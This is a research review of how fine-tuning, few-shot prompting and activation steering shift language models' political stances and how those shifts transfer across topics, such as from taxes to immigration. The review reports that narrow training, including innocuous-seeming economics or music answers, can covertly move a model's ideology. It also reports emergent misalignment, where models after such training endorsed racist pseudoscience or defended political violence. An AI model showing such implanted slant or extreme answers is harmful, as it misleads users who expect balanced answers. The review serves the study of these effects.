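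An intervention that mentions no person would be more informative. For example, the developer could train the model only on answers about taxes, then compare how its answers on other issues shift with how they shift when a prompt includes the word "conservative". Similar shifts would suggest that the role and the training draw on the same links between opinions. If the training changed only the model's answers on taxes, how it plays a conservative would be a poor guide to its own opinions.

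## Training a model on one political topic

Fine-tuning a model on plain questions and answers about tax policy can change its stance on taxes, even if it is never instructed to imitate anyone. The effect remains when the prompt contains nothing political.

Researchers who test for transfer this way use questions to measure a model's stance on several political topics, fine-tune a copy of the model on one topic, and then measure all the stances again. They repeat this for each topic and record the shifts in a table, with a row for each training topic and a column for each test topic. The diagonal cells show how far training on a topic moved the model's stance on that same topic, and the other cells show transfer. The developer in the running example mainly needs the cell in the economy row and the immigration column.

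### Six topics and two early models

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, filled in such a table for guns and crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science. They had GPT-4 write about 1,000 questions on each topic, modelled on Pew survey questions, with a left-wing and a right-wing answer to each. One question is whether the wealthy should pay higher taxes to help the economy recover from COVID-19, and the right-wing answer is that such taxes could discourage investment.

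For each topic and each side, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 of these examples. Before fine-tuning, they used a language model to remove any training question that touched on one of the other five topics. GPT-4 then labelled the fine-tuned models' answers as left, neutral or right. A model's score on a topic is its share of right-wing answers minus its share of left-wing answers, so it runs from −1 to +1.

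The published shares give these shifts in the immigration score:

| Topic of the training examples | GPT-3.5, left-wing examples | GPT-3.5, right-wing examples | Llama 2, left-wing examples | Llama 2, right-wing examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns and crime | −0.66 | +1.00 | −0.74 | 0.00 |
| Economy | −0.55 | +1.07 | −0.78 | +0.22 |
| Gender | −0.61 | +1.09 | −0.80 | +0.24 |
| Immigration | −0.70 | +1.16 | −0.98 | +0.90 |
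| Race | −0.55 | +1.07 | −0.73 | +0.11 |
| Science | −0.66 | +1.07 | −0.73 | +0.14 |

Right-wing examples about the economy moved GPT-3.5's immigration answers almost as far as right-wing examples about immigration did. (Its immigration score started at −0.29, so it could have moved at most 1.29 to the right.) In Llama 2, the economic examples had only a quarter of the effect of the immigration examples on immigration answers. The economic examples did shift both models' answers about the economy, by +1.72 in GPT-3.5 and +1.54 in Llama 2. The transfer ratio from the economy to immigration was therefore 0.62 in GPT-3.5 and 0.14 in Llama 2.

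Llama 2's immigration score started at −0.02, so it had about as much room to move left as right. Training on left-wing economics moved it 0.78 to the left, while training on right-wing economics moved it only 0.22 to the right. These shifts can be split into a move of 0.50 in the direction of the training and a leftward drift of 0.28 in both cases. Part of this drift is probably a side effect of fine-tuning, because Llama 2 also moved left when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, without any of their slanted examples.

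Training on immigration and testing on the other topics gives the immigration row:

| Topic of the test questions | GPT-3.5, left-wing examples | GPT-3.5, right-wing examples | Llama 2, left-wing examples | Llama 2, right-wing examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns and crime | −0.71 | +0.75 | −0.51 | −0.20 |
| Economy | −0.19 | +1.40 | −0.20 | +0.48 |
| Gender | −0.12 | +1.24 | −0.15 | +0.70 |
| Race | −0.15 | +1.35 | −0.11 | +0.64 |
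| Science | −0.08 | +0.68 | −0.47 | −0.06 |

Training GPT-3.5 on right-wing immigration examples moved its answers further right on the economy than on immigration. GPT-3.5 started at −0.78 on the economy and had more room to move right there, which makes this less surprising. The same examples moved Llama 2's answers on guns to the left. Its answers on the economy moved 0.48 to the right but ended slightly left of centre, at −0.18.

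The test prompt is a bigger problem than the ends of the scale. It instructed the models to give a response that "reflects a distinct political ideology", such as left, right or neutral. A model just trained on 1,000 examples of right-wing answers may well choose the right when told to choose a side. An ordinary user who asks about asylum gives no such instruction. The prompt probably also explains why Llama 2 looked neutral on immigration before training, since its score of −0.02 came from answers that were 50% left-wing, 48% right-wing and only 2% neutral.

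Chen and colleagues also considered whether the models had only picked up phrases that GPT-4 recognises as partisan. To check, they gave the models the Political Compass Test and had Claude 3 Sonnet label the answers. After right-wing economic training, GPT-3.5 moved 0.89 to the right and Llama 2 moved 0.11. The test includes economic statements, so not all of this shift is transfer to other topics, but the two models again differed greatly.

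Transfer required few examples, at least to the left. Training on 100 left-wing examples about gender lowered Llama 2's immigration score to about −0.7, while 100 right-wing examples barely changed it. The researchers also conclude that larger models are easier to shift, but their evidence is weak. Most of their comparisons are between different model families, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 moved less than the 7-billion-parameter version.

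### General and topic-specific neurons

Zhang and colleagues used the same questions and answers to look for the source of the transfer inside four newer models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on left-wing answers about a topic and another on right-wing answers. They then ran both copies on the same text and compared the activations of each neuron:

score of a neuron = √(average of (activation in the right-wing copy − activation in the left-wing copy)²)

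The average is over all the pieces of text in the answers. A high score means the neuron behaves very differently in the two copies. For each topic, the researchers listed the 5% of neurons with the highest scores. They call a neuron *general* if it is on all six lists, and 4.35% of all neurons are. The remaining neurons on each topic's list, 0.65% of all neurons, are *topic-specific*.

The paper describes the topic-specific neurons as unique to one topic, but the formula removes only neurons that appear on all six topic lists. A neuron on only the immigration, race and crime lists would therefore count as specific to each of those topics.

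About 87% of the neurons on any one of the six lists are on all the others. A general political stance inside the model would explain this overlap, but so might the scoring method. The score isn't adjusted for how much a neuron's activation normally varies, so neurons with large activations could make every list regardless of the training topic. The researchers could have checked this by comparing two copies of the model fine-tuned on opposite answers to a non-political question.

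Their patching test is better evidence that these neurons affect political answers. They recorded the activations of the chosen neurons in the right-wing copy and inserted them into the original model as it wrote its answers. Inserting the general neurons' activations moved the answers to the right across the six topics. Inserting the topic-specific neurons' activations mainly affected answers on the matching topic, with small shifts on the others. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these small shifts occur because the questions on different topics overlap slightly, but neurons shared by several topics could also be responsible.

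The researchers then fine-tuned each model on right-wing answers while freezing the general neurons, so that training couldn't change their parameters. They measured transfer as the square root of the average squared shift on the five untrained topics. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on immigration, freezing the general neurons reduced transfer from 0.68 to 0.48. When they froze randomly chosen neurons instead, transfer was 0.69. The models' stances on the trained topics still shifted with the general neurons frozen.

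Zhang and colleagues report that freezing the general neurons cut transfer by 20% on average. In three of the four models, this matches an absolute drop of about 0.2 on their measure. Relative to transfer under ordinary fine-tuning, the published scores fell by 33% to 40%, so freezing worked better than the 20% figure suggests.

Most of the transfer remained, however, and freezing more neurons didn't remove it. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on crime, transfer was 0.43 with lists of the top 5% of neurons and 0.70 with lists of the top 25%. They think longer lists separate the two kinds of neuron less precisely. But the larger frozen group includes all of the smaller one, so the shift must have reached the other topics through parts of the model that weren't frozen. The general neurons seem to be one route for transfer, but not the only one.

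### Two hundred answers about economics

The training answers in these two studies took sides on openly political questions. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (July 2026) tests whether much drier text has the same effect. The researchers had Claude Opus 4 answer 200 technical economics questions from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced perspective. All the answers are in academic prose, and the instructions ruled out political parties, politicians and culture-war subjects. On what governments should tax, for example, the right-leaning answer argues for taxing consumption, and the left-leaning one argues for taxing capital income and wealth.

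They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set of answers and tested it with open questions in ten other categories, including criminal justice, the environment, health and history before 1900. GPT-4.1 also scored each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left), so a negative shift means a move to the right, the reverse of the tables above. The average shift was −0.186 after training on right-leaning economics answers and +0.168 after training on left-leaning ones.

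The paper's breakdown by category gives slightly larger averages, of about 0.20 in each direction. Right-leaning economics moved all ten categories to the right, criminal justice the most (−0.32) and cultural taste the least (−0.13). The researchers ran several variations, and the published results for the ten categories average out as follows:

| What GPT-4.1 learned from | Right-leaning version | Left-leaning version |
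|---|---|---|
| Training on 200 economics answers | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| Five of those answers in the prompt, without training | −0.01 | +0.15 |
| Training on 200 economics answers and 200 ordinary ones | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| Training on 62 business and finance answers | −0.13 | +0.15 |
| Training on 100 answers preferring country music (right) or pop, indie and hip-hop (left) | −0.22 | +0.15 |
| Training on about 150 answers praising classical music (right) or all music (left) | −0.03 | +0.16 |

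Mixing in ordinary questions and answers, on subjects such as programming, limited the effect of right-leaning training much more than that of left-leaning training. The right-trained model was still significantly shifted in only two of the ten categories, the environment and science, while the left-trained model was still shifted in all ten, by about half as much as before. The researchers suggest that this is because GPT-4.1 already leans left, and right-leaning examples have to overcome that lean.

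The closest match to the developer's situation is a smaller experiment that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 147 human-written questions and answers about tax and economic policy, taken from the websites of three right-leaning American think tanks. The model moved right in every category, by 0.07 on average and by 0.14 on the environment. A similar shift on immigration seems likely, but immigration was not one of the ten categories and nobody has measured it.

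The direction of these shifts doesn't depend on the judge, since judges from three other model families gave very similar results. The researchers also used 159 questions that needed no judge, each with one left-wing and one right-wing option. The original model chose the left-wing option 70% of the time, compared with 42% after training on right-leaning economics and 86% after training on left-leaning economics.

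The right-wing training also made the model more sensitive to the order of the options. Reversing the order changed the original model's usual choice on 18% of the questions and the right-trained model's on 40%. An earlier version of the test always listed the right-wing option first, which made the shift to the right look about 40% larger than it was. A developer who tested only one order could mistake a stronger tendency to pick the first option for a change in political stance.

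The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Training GPT-4.1 on right-leaning economic arguments moved its economic coordinate on the Political Compass from −8.38 to −4.00. Training it on the same arguments in a conversational tone moved the coordinate to +1.38, although that version had produced the smaller shift in the ten categories.

### Putting the examples in the prompt instead

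Few-shot prompting means including a few example answers in the prompt and leaving the model unchanged. To compare this with fine-tuning, *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* gave the original GPT-4.1 five of the economics questions with their answers and told it to continue in the same style and with the same values on all topics. The paper repeated this with five different sets of examples.

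On new economics questions, the right-leaning examples worked nearly as well in the prompt as in fine-tuning, with a shift of −0.21 compared with −0.26. In the other ten categories, putting them in the prompt had almost no effect on average. On criminal justice, it moved the answers 0.11 to the left, while fine-tuning moved them 0.31 to the right. The left-leaning examples transferred much better from the prompt, producing about three-quarters of the shift from fine-tuning.

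A developer who follows the researchers' recommendation to preview right-leaning tax training this way could therefore see almost no effect on other topics, even if fine-tuning changes the model a lot.

The difference may not come from training itself, since the prompted model had five examples, while the fine-tuned one went through 200 examples four times. A prompt with 50 or 200 examples would make a fairer comparison. The model's starting position may also matter. A left-leaning economist's views on crime and schools are probably close to what GPT-4.1 would write anyway, so a few examples are enough to bring them out.

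### Balanced economics and classical music

The political lean of the training examples did not always match the direction the model moved. Training on balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right in all ten categories, by 0.05 on average. On the Political Compass, the balanced version scored −3.50 on the economic axis, slightly to the right of the version trained on right-leaning answers.

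The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the main experiment with Gemma 3 12B:

| Training examples | Average shift in Gemma 3 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | −0.039 | −0.056 to −0.021 |
| Balanced economics | −0.060 | −0.068 to −0.053 |
| Left-leaning economics | +0.087 | +0.071 to +0.103 |

These shifts are much smaller than GPT-4.1's. The right-leaning answers had no more effect than the balanced ones, so their conservative content can't explain Gemma's move to the right. Someone who had tested only the right-leaning answers would probably have attributed the shift to that content. In GPT-4.1, though, right-leaning answers had about four times the effect of balanced ones.

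The classical-music examples were a different kind of exception. They express the view that good taste is real and that people have to cultivate it, so the researchers expected them to push the model to the right. The model moved right on relationships between people (−0.19) and slightly on cultural taste (−0.08), but it moved left on the environment (+0.08) and on politics outside the West (+0.10). The researchers think the model had taken on the character of a snobbish music professor, who isn't obviously right-wing.

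If this explanation is correct, the model's other opinions shift toward those of the kind of person who would plausibly have written the training examples. The country-music results are consistent with this, because those 100 short answers contain no policy, yet they moved GPT-4.1 at least as far to the right as 200 answers about economics. On Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, the original model agreed most with the Greens, while the country-music version agreed most with the AfD, the party furthest to the right in parliament, with a weighted score of 89%. The AfD campaigns against immigration, so the model's stance on immigration may have moved too, but the published scores aren't broken down by issue.

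The training also affected answers about physical directions. Models trained on right-wing economics were more likely than the original to choose right over left, clockwise over anticlockwise and starboard over port. The left-trained models did the opposite. The researchers suspect a shallow association between words. If so, some of the apparent change in ideology could also reflect an association with the label "right-wing" rather than a set of connected opinions.

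### Emergent misalignment

The best-known example of narrow training with broad effects involves computer code rather than politics. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security flaws, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* builds on that work. Other groups have since produced the same effect with bad medical advice and with examples of cheating on tasks.

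The main difference is in the training examples. Insecure code is bad code, so a model that becomes generally harmful after training on it has extended a flaw already present in its examples. The economics answers are defensible, and economists hold both views. The answers also passed OpenAI's automatic moderation check for fine-tuning data.

Even so, the politically trained models produced some extreme answers. The researchers wrote 85 leading questions to draw out extreme right-wing views and 85 to draw out extreme left-wing ones, and a judge scored the answers from 0 to 1. On the right-wing questions, the original GPT-4.1 scored 0.09, the version trained on right-leaning economics 0.28 and the country-music version 0.65. Some answers endorsed racist pseudoscience. On the left-wing questions, training on left-leaning economics raised the score from 0.11 to 0.37, and some answers defended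 political violence.

Ideology explains only part of this. The version trained on balanced economics also scored 0.28 on the right-wing questions, the same as the right-trained version. The right-trained version scored 0.31 on the left-wing questions, not far below the left-trained version. If it had only become more conservative, it should have become less willing to defend communist violence. Fine-tuning probably also weakened GPT-4.1's earlier training to reject extreme premises, a known side effect even when the examples are harmless.

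There are two main explanations for why the effects of narrow training spread, and both could apply to political opinions. Soligo and colleagues argue that a broad change is easier for a model to learn than a narrow one. Training examples about economics don't teach the model to stay liberal on crime, so they don't penalise a general move to the right. Minegishi and colleagues attribute the spread to models storing many features in overlapping groups of neurons, so that strengthening one feature also strengthens others. The paper on the economics experiments does not identify a cause.

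The two findings differ somewhat under few-shot prompting. Putting insecure code in the prompt produced almost no misalignment, while putting left-leaning economics in the prompt produced most of the political shift. Prompting may be enough to bring out opinions that a model's training already allows, but not answers that its safety training suppresses.

### Sports teams

The training text in Terry's experiment had even less to do with politics than the music answers. Each example paired the question "What's your favorite sports team?" with a team's name. One copy of Qwen 2.5 32B was trained on 99 Southern answers and another on 98 coastal ones, but their political answers changed in similar ways, as described earlier.

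The training seems to have damaged the models' answers as well as shifted them. Terry asked for ratings from 0 to 9 and recorded the probability of each number. The original model put at least 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions. Both trained copies spread their probability much more widely. For example, they sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1, whereas the original almost always answered 9.

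Terry then asked the trained copies to explain some of these unusual ratings. A few explanations supported the rating. Others were nonsense or contradicted it, for example by calling marriage equality a basic right after a rating of 1. The coastal copy gave incoherent explanations more often than the Southern one. The copies often gave the immigration enforcement agency ICE a rating of 0, but calling that a stance would be a mistake if they can't give a relevant reason for it. An incoherent explanation doesn't prove that the rating was random, though.

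A table of shifts filled in from single numbers can mislead. A large change in the immigration column may reflect a new opinion or a less reliable model, and asking the model for written reasons is a simple way to check which.

### Training a model to match the public

Fine-tuning can train a model to match a range of political opinions instead of moving it left or right. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to reproduce the spread of Americans' answers to Pew survey questions. If 54% of respondents call education spending a top priority and 34% call it important, the model should give those answers with probabilities of 54% and 34%.

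Training brought the model's probabilities closer to the public's answers on questions that the model hadn't seen. The average distance between them, where 0 means that they are identical, was 0.22 before training and 0.13 afterwards. Whether the improvement carried over to a different topic depended on how closely the two topics were related. Jo gives politics and trust in institutions as an example of a related pair.

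This gives some support to using correlations to predict transfer. If the link between topics matters, training a model on Americans' views about taxes should help it predict their views about immigration more than it helps with unrelated subjects. But the model was learning to predict the public's opinions, which GPT-4o could already do fairly well without sharing them. The model also had only 1 billion parameters, so it is a poor guide to the models that companies use. Elsewhere in the study, training on answers to a television quiz show made the model worse at creative tasks, so side effects outside the trained subject occur here too.

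### Why some predictions held and others failed

The most important difference between the experiments is probably how clearly the training examples point to a political side. In the data that Chen and colleagues used, GPT-4 classified 89% of the right-wing answers about the economy as right-wing. The economics answers in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* are less partisan but still follow recognisable schools of thought. Even the country-music examples point clearly to a side. Six language models from different companies labelled the country and hip-hop answers without being told the intended side, and when they chose a side, it matched the intended one 91% of the time.

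A team name carries much less information. Many liberals support Southern teams, and a model that learns to answer "Clemson football" has no attitude or argument to generalise from. The country-music answers include reasons, such as that the storytelling feels real or that the lyrics are suitable for children. This would explain why about 100 examples of taste moved one model in the predicted direction, while about 100 examples of team loyalty did not move another model that way.

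We can't be sure, because the two experiments also used different models and training settings. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on Terry's team names and Qwen on the music answers would show which difference matters. Adding a reason to each team name would also test whether the predicted shift appears.

The test questions also matter. Chen and colleagues asked for an answer with a distinct ideology, and Zhang and colleagues asked for one with a political leaning, which their judge could label only as left or right. Such prompts encourage a model to choose a side and apply it to everything. The economics experiments used ordinary open questions and found smaller shifts. GPT-4.1's average shift of about 0.20 would be about 0.40 on a scale from −1 to +1, compared with GPT-3.5's shift of 1.07 on immigration. The models, examples and judges also differ, so the prompt probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

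Training strength could explain some of the differences between models. Gemma 3 moved less than GPT-4.1, but the researchers trained Gemma with a method that adjusts only a limited set of added parameters. When they halved the number of these parameters, the shift after training on right-leaning economics shrank from −0.039 to −0.020. Gemma's small shift therefore doesn't show that its political opinions are less closely linked than GPT-4.1's. A developer who trains for longer, or changes more parameters, may get more transfer from the same examples.

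Finally, transfer to the left seems easier to produce than transfer to the right. It took fewer examples in Llama 2, persisted when the examples were mixed with ordinary data in GPT-4.1, and was larger in Gemma. GPT-3.5 on immigration is an exception, but it had little room to move left. The developer in the running example wants a conservative change on taxes, which is the harder direction. If the training set consists entirely of recognisably right-wing examples, the model's stance on immigration may well move right too. If those examples are mixed into a larger set of ordinary ones, the results for GPT-4.1 suggest that much of that transfer could disappear. The researchers didn't report how much of the intended economic shift remained after mixing, so the developer would have to check that the stance on taxes had still changed.

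## Steering a model's internal activations

Activation steering can push a trained model to the political left or right without further training or a change to its prompt. Researchers find a direction in the model's activations that separates liberal from conservative text, then add it to the activations while the model writes. An activation is a list of numbers, and a direction is a list of the same length that sets how much to raise or lower each number. If one direction controlled all of a model's political stances, a single push to the right would make its answers on both taxes and immigration more conservative.

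### From voting records to a direction

To find such a direction, researchers need examples whose ideology they already know. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) used members of the US Congress, whom political scientists have scored on a scale called DW-NOMINATE. The scores come from a statistical model that uses only votes, placing two legislators close together if they usually vote the same way and far apart if they rarely do. The scale's main dimension runs from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative).

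A score summarises a legislator's votes on every subject, including taxes and immigration, so a direction learned from these scores represents ideology in general. In the common-factor model, steering along this direction should change the language model's ideology and, through it, every stance that depends on it.

Kim and colleagues wrote 552 prompts, one for each politician in the data for the 2019–2021 Congress. Each prompt asked for a statement by that politician and supplied the opening words, "In 2019, [name] said that". They gave the prompts to three small chat models, Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, and recorded the output of every attention head, a part of the model that brings in information from earlier in the text. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers.

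For each head, they then fitted a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts the politician's score from the activations:

ŷ = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃ + …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the numbers in the head's output, θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the weights the probe learns, and ŷ is the predicted DW-NOMINATE score. Ridge regression fits these weights to the scores while penalising large ones, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

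### What the probes can read

Kim and colleagues fitted the probes on half of the politicians and tested them on the other half. In each model, the best head's predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores. Averaging the 32 best heads raised this to between 0.86 and 0.89. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians, the best head's correlation was only about 0.15. More flexible probes did no better than weighted sums, so a linear direction seems to capture most of the information.

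Recognising a politician's party could explain much of this accuracy. If Congress had two parties of equal size whose scores didn't overlap, a probe that detected only party would reach 0.87 by giving everyone in a party the same score, and 0.75 by ranking the members of each party at random.

The probes also worked on subjects that aren't members of either party. Kim and colleagues had the models start writing reports as 400 American news outlets and applied the same probes without retraining them. The predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, whose politically mixed panels judge articles. In an essay Mistral wrote on immigration, a probe gave liberal scores to the passage about immigrants' contributions and conservative scores to the passage about the problems they might cause. The researchers present this as an illustration and didn't test it systematically.

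For 411 parties outside the United States, the correlation in Llama 2 was 0.53. It was about 0.9 in Australia, Canada and New Zealand, but weak or negative in some other countries.

A control experiment in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Nourji, 2026) suggests that the probes partly detect information the model has stored about a named person. Nourji asked three models to spell the names of members of Congress backwards, a task unrelated to politics. Probes fitted to these activations still reached 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.83 to 0.88 when the prompt asked for a political statement. For members of the European Parliament in 1999–2004, probes reached only 0.42 to 0.67. Members of Congress from the same years were about as easy to predict as recent ones, so the age of the data doesn't explain the lower scores.

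### Adding the direction while the model writes

To steer a model, Kim and colleagues reused the probe's weights as a direction:

x′ = x + α × σ × θ

- x is the head's normal output, and x′ is the output that replaces it.
- θ is the list of weights from that head's probe.
- σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations, which scales the push to their normal variation.
- α is the strength of the push, with positive values for conservative and negative values for liberal.

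Suppose one number in the output is 0.30, its weight is 0.02 and σ is 0.5. Setting α to 20 changes the number to 0.30 + 20 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.50, and setting α to −20 changes it to 0.10. Kim and colleagues made this adjustment to the 16 to 96 most predictive heads at every step of text generation.

The models wrote 1,134 short texts on nine issues, including immigration, abortion, gun control and climate change. GPT-4o rated the ideology of each text's writer on a seven-point scale. On a sample of 21 texts, its ratings closely matched the average rating from ten people. All three models wrote more conservative texts at larger values of α. When the researchers steered at least 64 heads, the correlation between α and the rating was 0.61 for Llama 2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna.

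Without steering, Llama 2 generated text in favor of a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. With α at 20, it generated text in favor of controlled immigration based on merit and the country's needs. The text on same-sex marriage was less coherent. It began with the view that people should be able to marry whomever they choose, but then defined marriage as between a man and a woman.

Steering also worked on two events that happened after Llama 2's training data ended, a nuclear energy law and the 2023 strike by American car workers. The researchers gave the model a list of facts about each event. When steered to the right, Llama 2 called the strike unnecessary. The correlation between α and the ratings was 0.48 for the law and 0.47 for the strike, each based on 21 texts. The model couldn't have been repeating opinions about these events from its training text, so the direction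 seems to affect more than memorised positions.

### One direction, three tasks

Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, tested the same kind of direction on three political tasks other than writing a conservative essay. (This is a different Zhang from the one who led the study of political neurons.) The models were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

The first task was to judge whether a statement was liberal, conservative or neutral. Zhang had GPT-4o mini write 240 one-sentence statements in the names of members of Congress, 40 on each of six topics, including abortion, a border wall and military aid to Ukraine. Each model then judged the statements at seven steering strengths, from −30 to +30.

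Steering 32 of Llama 2's heads to the left made it call most of the statements conservative, and steering them to the right made it call most of them liberal. Zhang interprets this as a shift in the model's own viewpoint, since more statements look conservative from further left.

The table gives the correlation between the strength of the push and the average judgement. A negative correlation, as in Llama 2, means that pushing the model to the left made it call more statements conservative, and a positive one means that it called more of them liberal.

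| Model | 8 heads steered | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 | +0.88 | +0.43 | −0.55 | +0.94 | +0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.67 | +0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 mostly respond in opposite ways. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen, the sign of the result also depends on how many heads Zhang steered. For Llama 3.1, the result is +0.88 with 8 heads, −0.55 with 32 and +0.94 with 64.

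Each correlation comes from only seven averages, so anything weaker than about 0.75 could easily be chance. That includes both of the sign changes within a model, but the difference between the two Llama models is less easily explained by chance. The correlations measure how steadily the judgements changed, not how many of them changed.

Zhang suggests that Llama 3.1 treats its own ideology and the ideology of the text as the same thing. A simpler possibility is that steering the model to the left makes the word "liberal" more likely, whatever the question.

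In the second task, the models predicted a vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump, answering as a liberal or as a conservative. Zhang used 40 wordings and limited the steering strength to ±20, because stronger steering often produced unreadable answers. When answering as liberals, all three models chose Biden almost every time, regardless of steering strength. The models differed when answering as conservatives. Steering barely changed Qwen's answers. Steering towards conservatism made Llama 3.1 more likely to predict a vote for Trump, but it made Llama 2 more likely to predict a vote for Biden.

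Zhang thinks that voting may depend on something other than this direction, such as social identity, or that preference training may have made the models cautious about elections. But neither idea explains why Llama 2 moved the wrong way. Llama 2's judgements of the 240 statements suggest another explanation. If a push to the right makes the model rate other people as more liberal, it may rate the voter in the prompt as more liberal too. This explanation holds only if the model was predicting someone else's vote, which is unclear because the paper gives the opening of the answer as "The person would" in one place and "I would" in another.

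The third task, which Zhang gave only to Llama 2, was to rewrite the 240 statements in neutral language. GPT-5 judged the results. Steering the model left made the rewritten statements more left-wing, and steering it right made them more right-wing and sometimes incoherent. In one case, the left-steered model added a reference to "systemic oppression" to a sentence about transgender pupils, although the instruction was to remove bias.

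Steering Llama 2 along the same direction made its rewriting more conservative, its judgements of other people's statements more liberal and its predicted votes more favourable to Biden. A developer who tested only the votes would have concluded that steering had moved the model to the left.

### Steering in other languages

Gurgurov and colleagues calculated their directions more simply. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts, averaged each head's activations for the two groups, and took the difference between the averages. They scaled each direction to a length of 1, so their values of α aren't comparable with those of Kim and colleagues.

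Steering 256 attention heads in English moved the model's Political Compass coordinates the intended way with all 11 wordings of the prompt. The steering direction derived from English texts also shifted the model's answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. This suggests that the model uses some of the same political representation across these languages.

But steering also stopped the model from answering properly in some languages. These are the average numbers of unusable answers to the 62 statements, with α at 25:

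| Language | Without steering | Pushed towards conservative | Pushed towards liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |

When steered to the left in Turkish, the model gave usable answers to fewer than half of the statements. Its coordinates then depend partly on which statements it stopped answering, so a shift in the coordinates is weak evidence of a change in ideology.

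*Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) tries to make steering more consistent by aligning each language's activations with the English ones, then applying a single direction derived from pairs of opposing Political Compass statements. In *Steering Towards Fairness*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) use similar pairs to reduce political slant in Mistral and DeepSeek models. Researchers would need to test a direction derived from Compass statements on other questions before concluding that it changes ideology in general.

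### How strong steering damages a model

Even in English, strong steering eventually makes the text incoherent. When Kim and colleagues set the steering strength α beyond ±30, GPT-4o rated fewer than 40% of the texts as coherent. In one example with α at −50, Mistral kept repeating the phrase "or are not able to work".

Steering can make a model's answers worse before its text becomes unreadable. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features, which are directions that a separate program had found in the model's activations. At steering strengths between −5 and +5 on the study's scale, the model did about as well as usual on a test of general knowledge, but beyond that range its accuracy fell sharply. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) compared a commercial steering tool with ordinary prompting and found that steering substantially reduced the quality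 of the answers even when it had the intended effect.

A summary score can also improve even when steering does not work as intended. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* tested steering as a way to reduce social stereotypes. Steering reduced stereotyped answers in pretrained models, as it was meant to, but in fine-tuned models it mainly reduced answers unrelated to the stereotype. Similarly, a model might write fewer pro-immigration texts after steering because it has started to write nonsense.

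### Why a readable direction may not control the model

A probe is trained to use anything in the activations that predicts the label. Suppose a model stores a politician's party in one activation and uses another to determine what stance to write. Among politicians, the two would be highly correlated, so a probe could put nearly all its weight on party and still predict voting scores very well. Adding to the party activation would then have little effect on the stance.

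One of Llama 2's ten most predictive heads is in layer 26, but when Kim and colleagues steered only heads in layers 22 to 32, the political slant of the texts didn't change. The correlation between the steering strength α and the slant rating was −0.02, compared with 0.54 for the earlier layers. The late layers contain information about ideology, but earlier layers may already have determined the text's content.

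Models also use less political information than a probe can extract from their activations. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B guess the party of members of Congress from 190,491 tweets, one at a time. The model was right 64.4% of the time. A probe on the layer 18 activations separated the parties much better, and with a suitable cut-off would get roughly 83% right if each party's scores followed a bell curve. Part of this advantage comes from training the probe on labelled tweets, which the model wasn't given.

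Steering along Tam's direction often changed the text in the expected way. When Tam pushed left, the model completed a sentence about government health insurance for all by calling it more equitable. When Tam pushed right, the model called the policy a nightmare for taxpayers and attributed the remark to a Republican congressman, though Tam couldn't trace the quotation. But the model opposed repealing Obamacare, the health insurance law that Republicans wanted to abolish, whichever way Tam pushed. Removing the direction didn't reliably make the text neutral either, as the sentence about health insurance still came out conservative.

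Chat training may weaken the link between a direction inside the model and the text it writes. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), Tam added the same political features to the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. With a feature for attacks on Biden, the base model called the government's diversity programmes "a joke", while the chat model described what they were for. Tam's conclusion that chat training cuts the connection between political representations and output is too strong, because the full party direction changed the same chat model's text in *The Amplifying Mirror*. The full direction also moved the model's internal party score about eight times as far as the strongest single feature did at the same setting.

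### Politics mixed with tone and format

Steering a model along some directions unrelated to politics changes its political answers. In the 2026 workshop paper *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues steered models along directions for emotions and gave them Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, a questionnaire that matches users with parties. In Mistral 7B, positive emotions moved answers on individual policies to the left, and negative emotions moved them to the right. The ranking of the parties stayed stable in all 84 conditions, so a developer who looked only at the best-matching party would have missed the changes.

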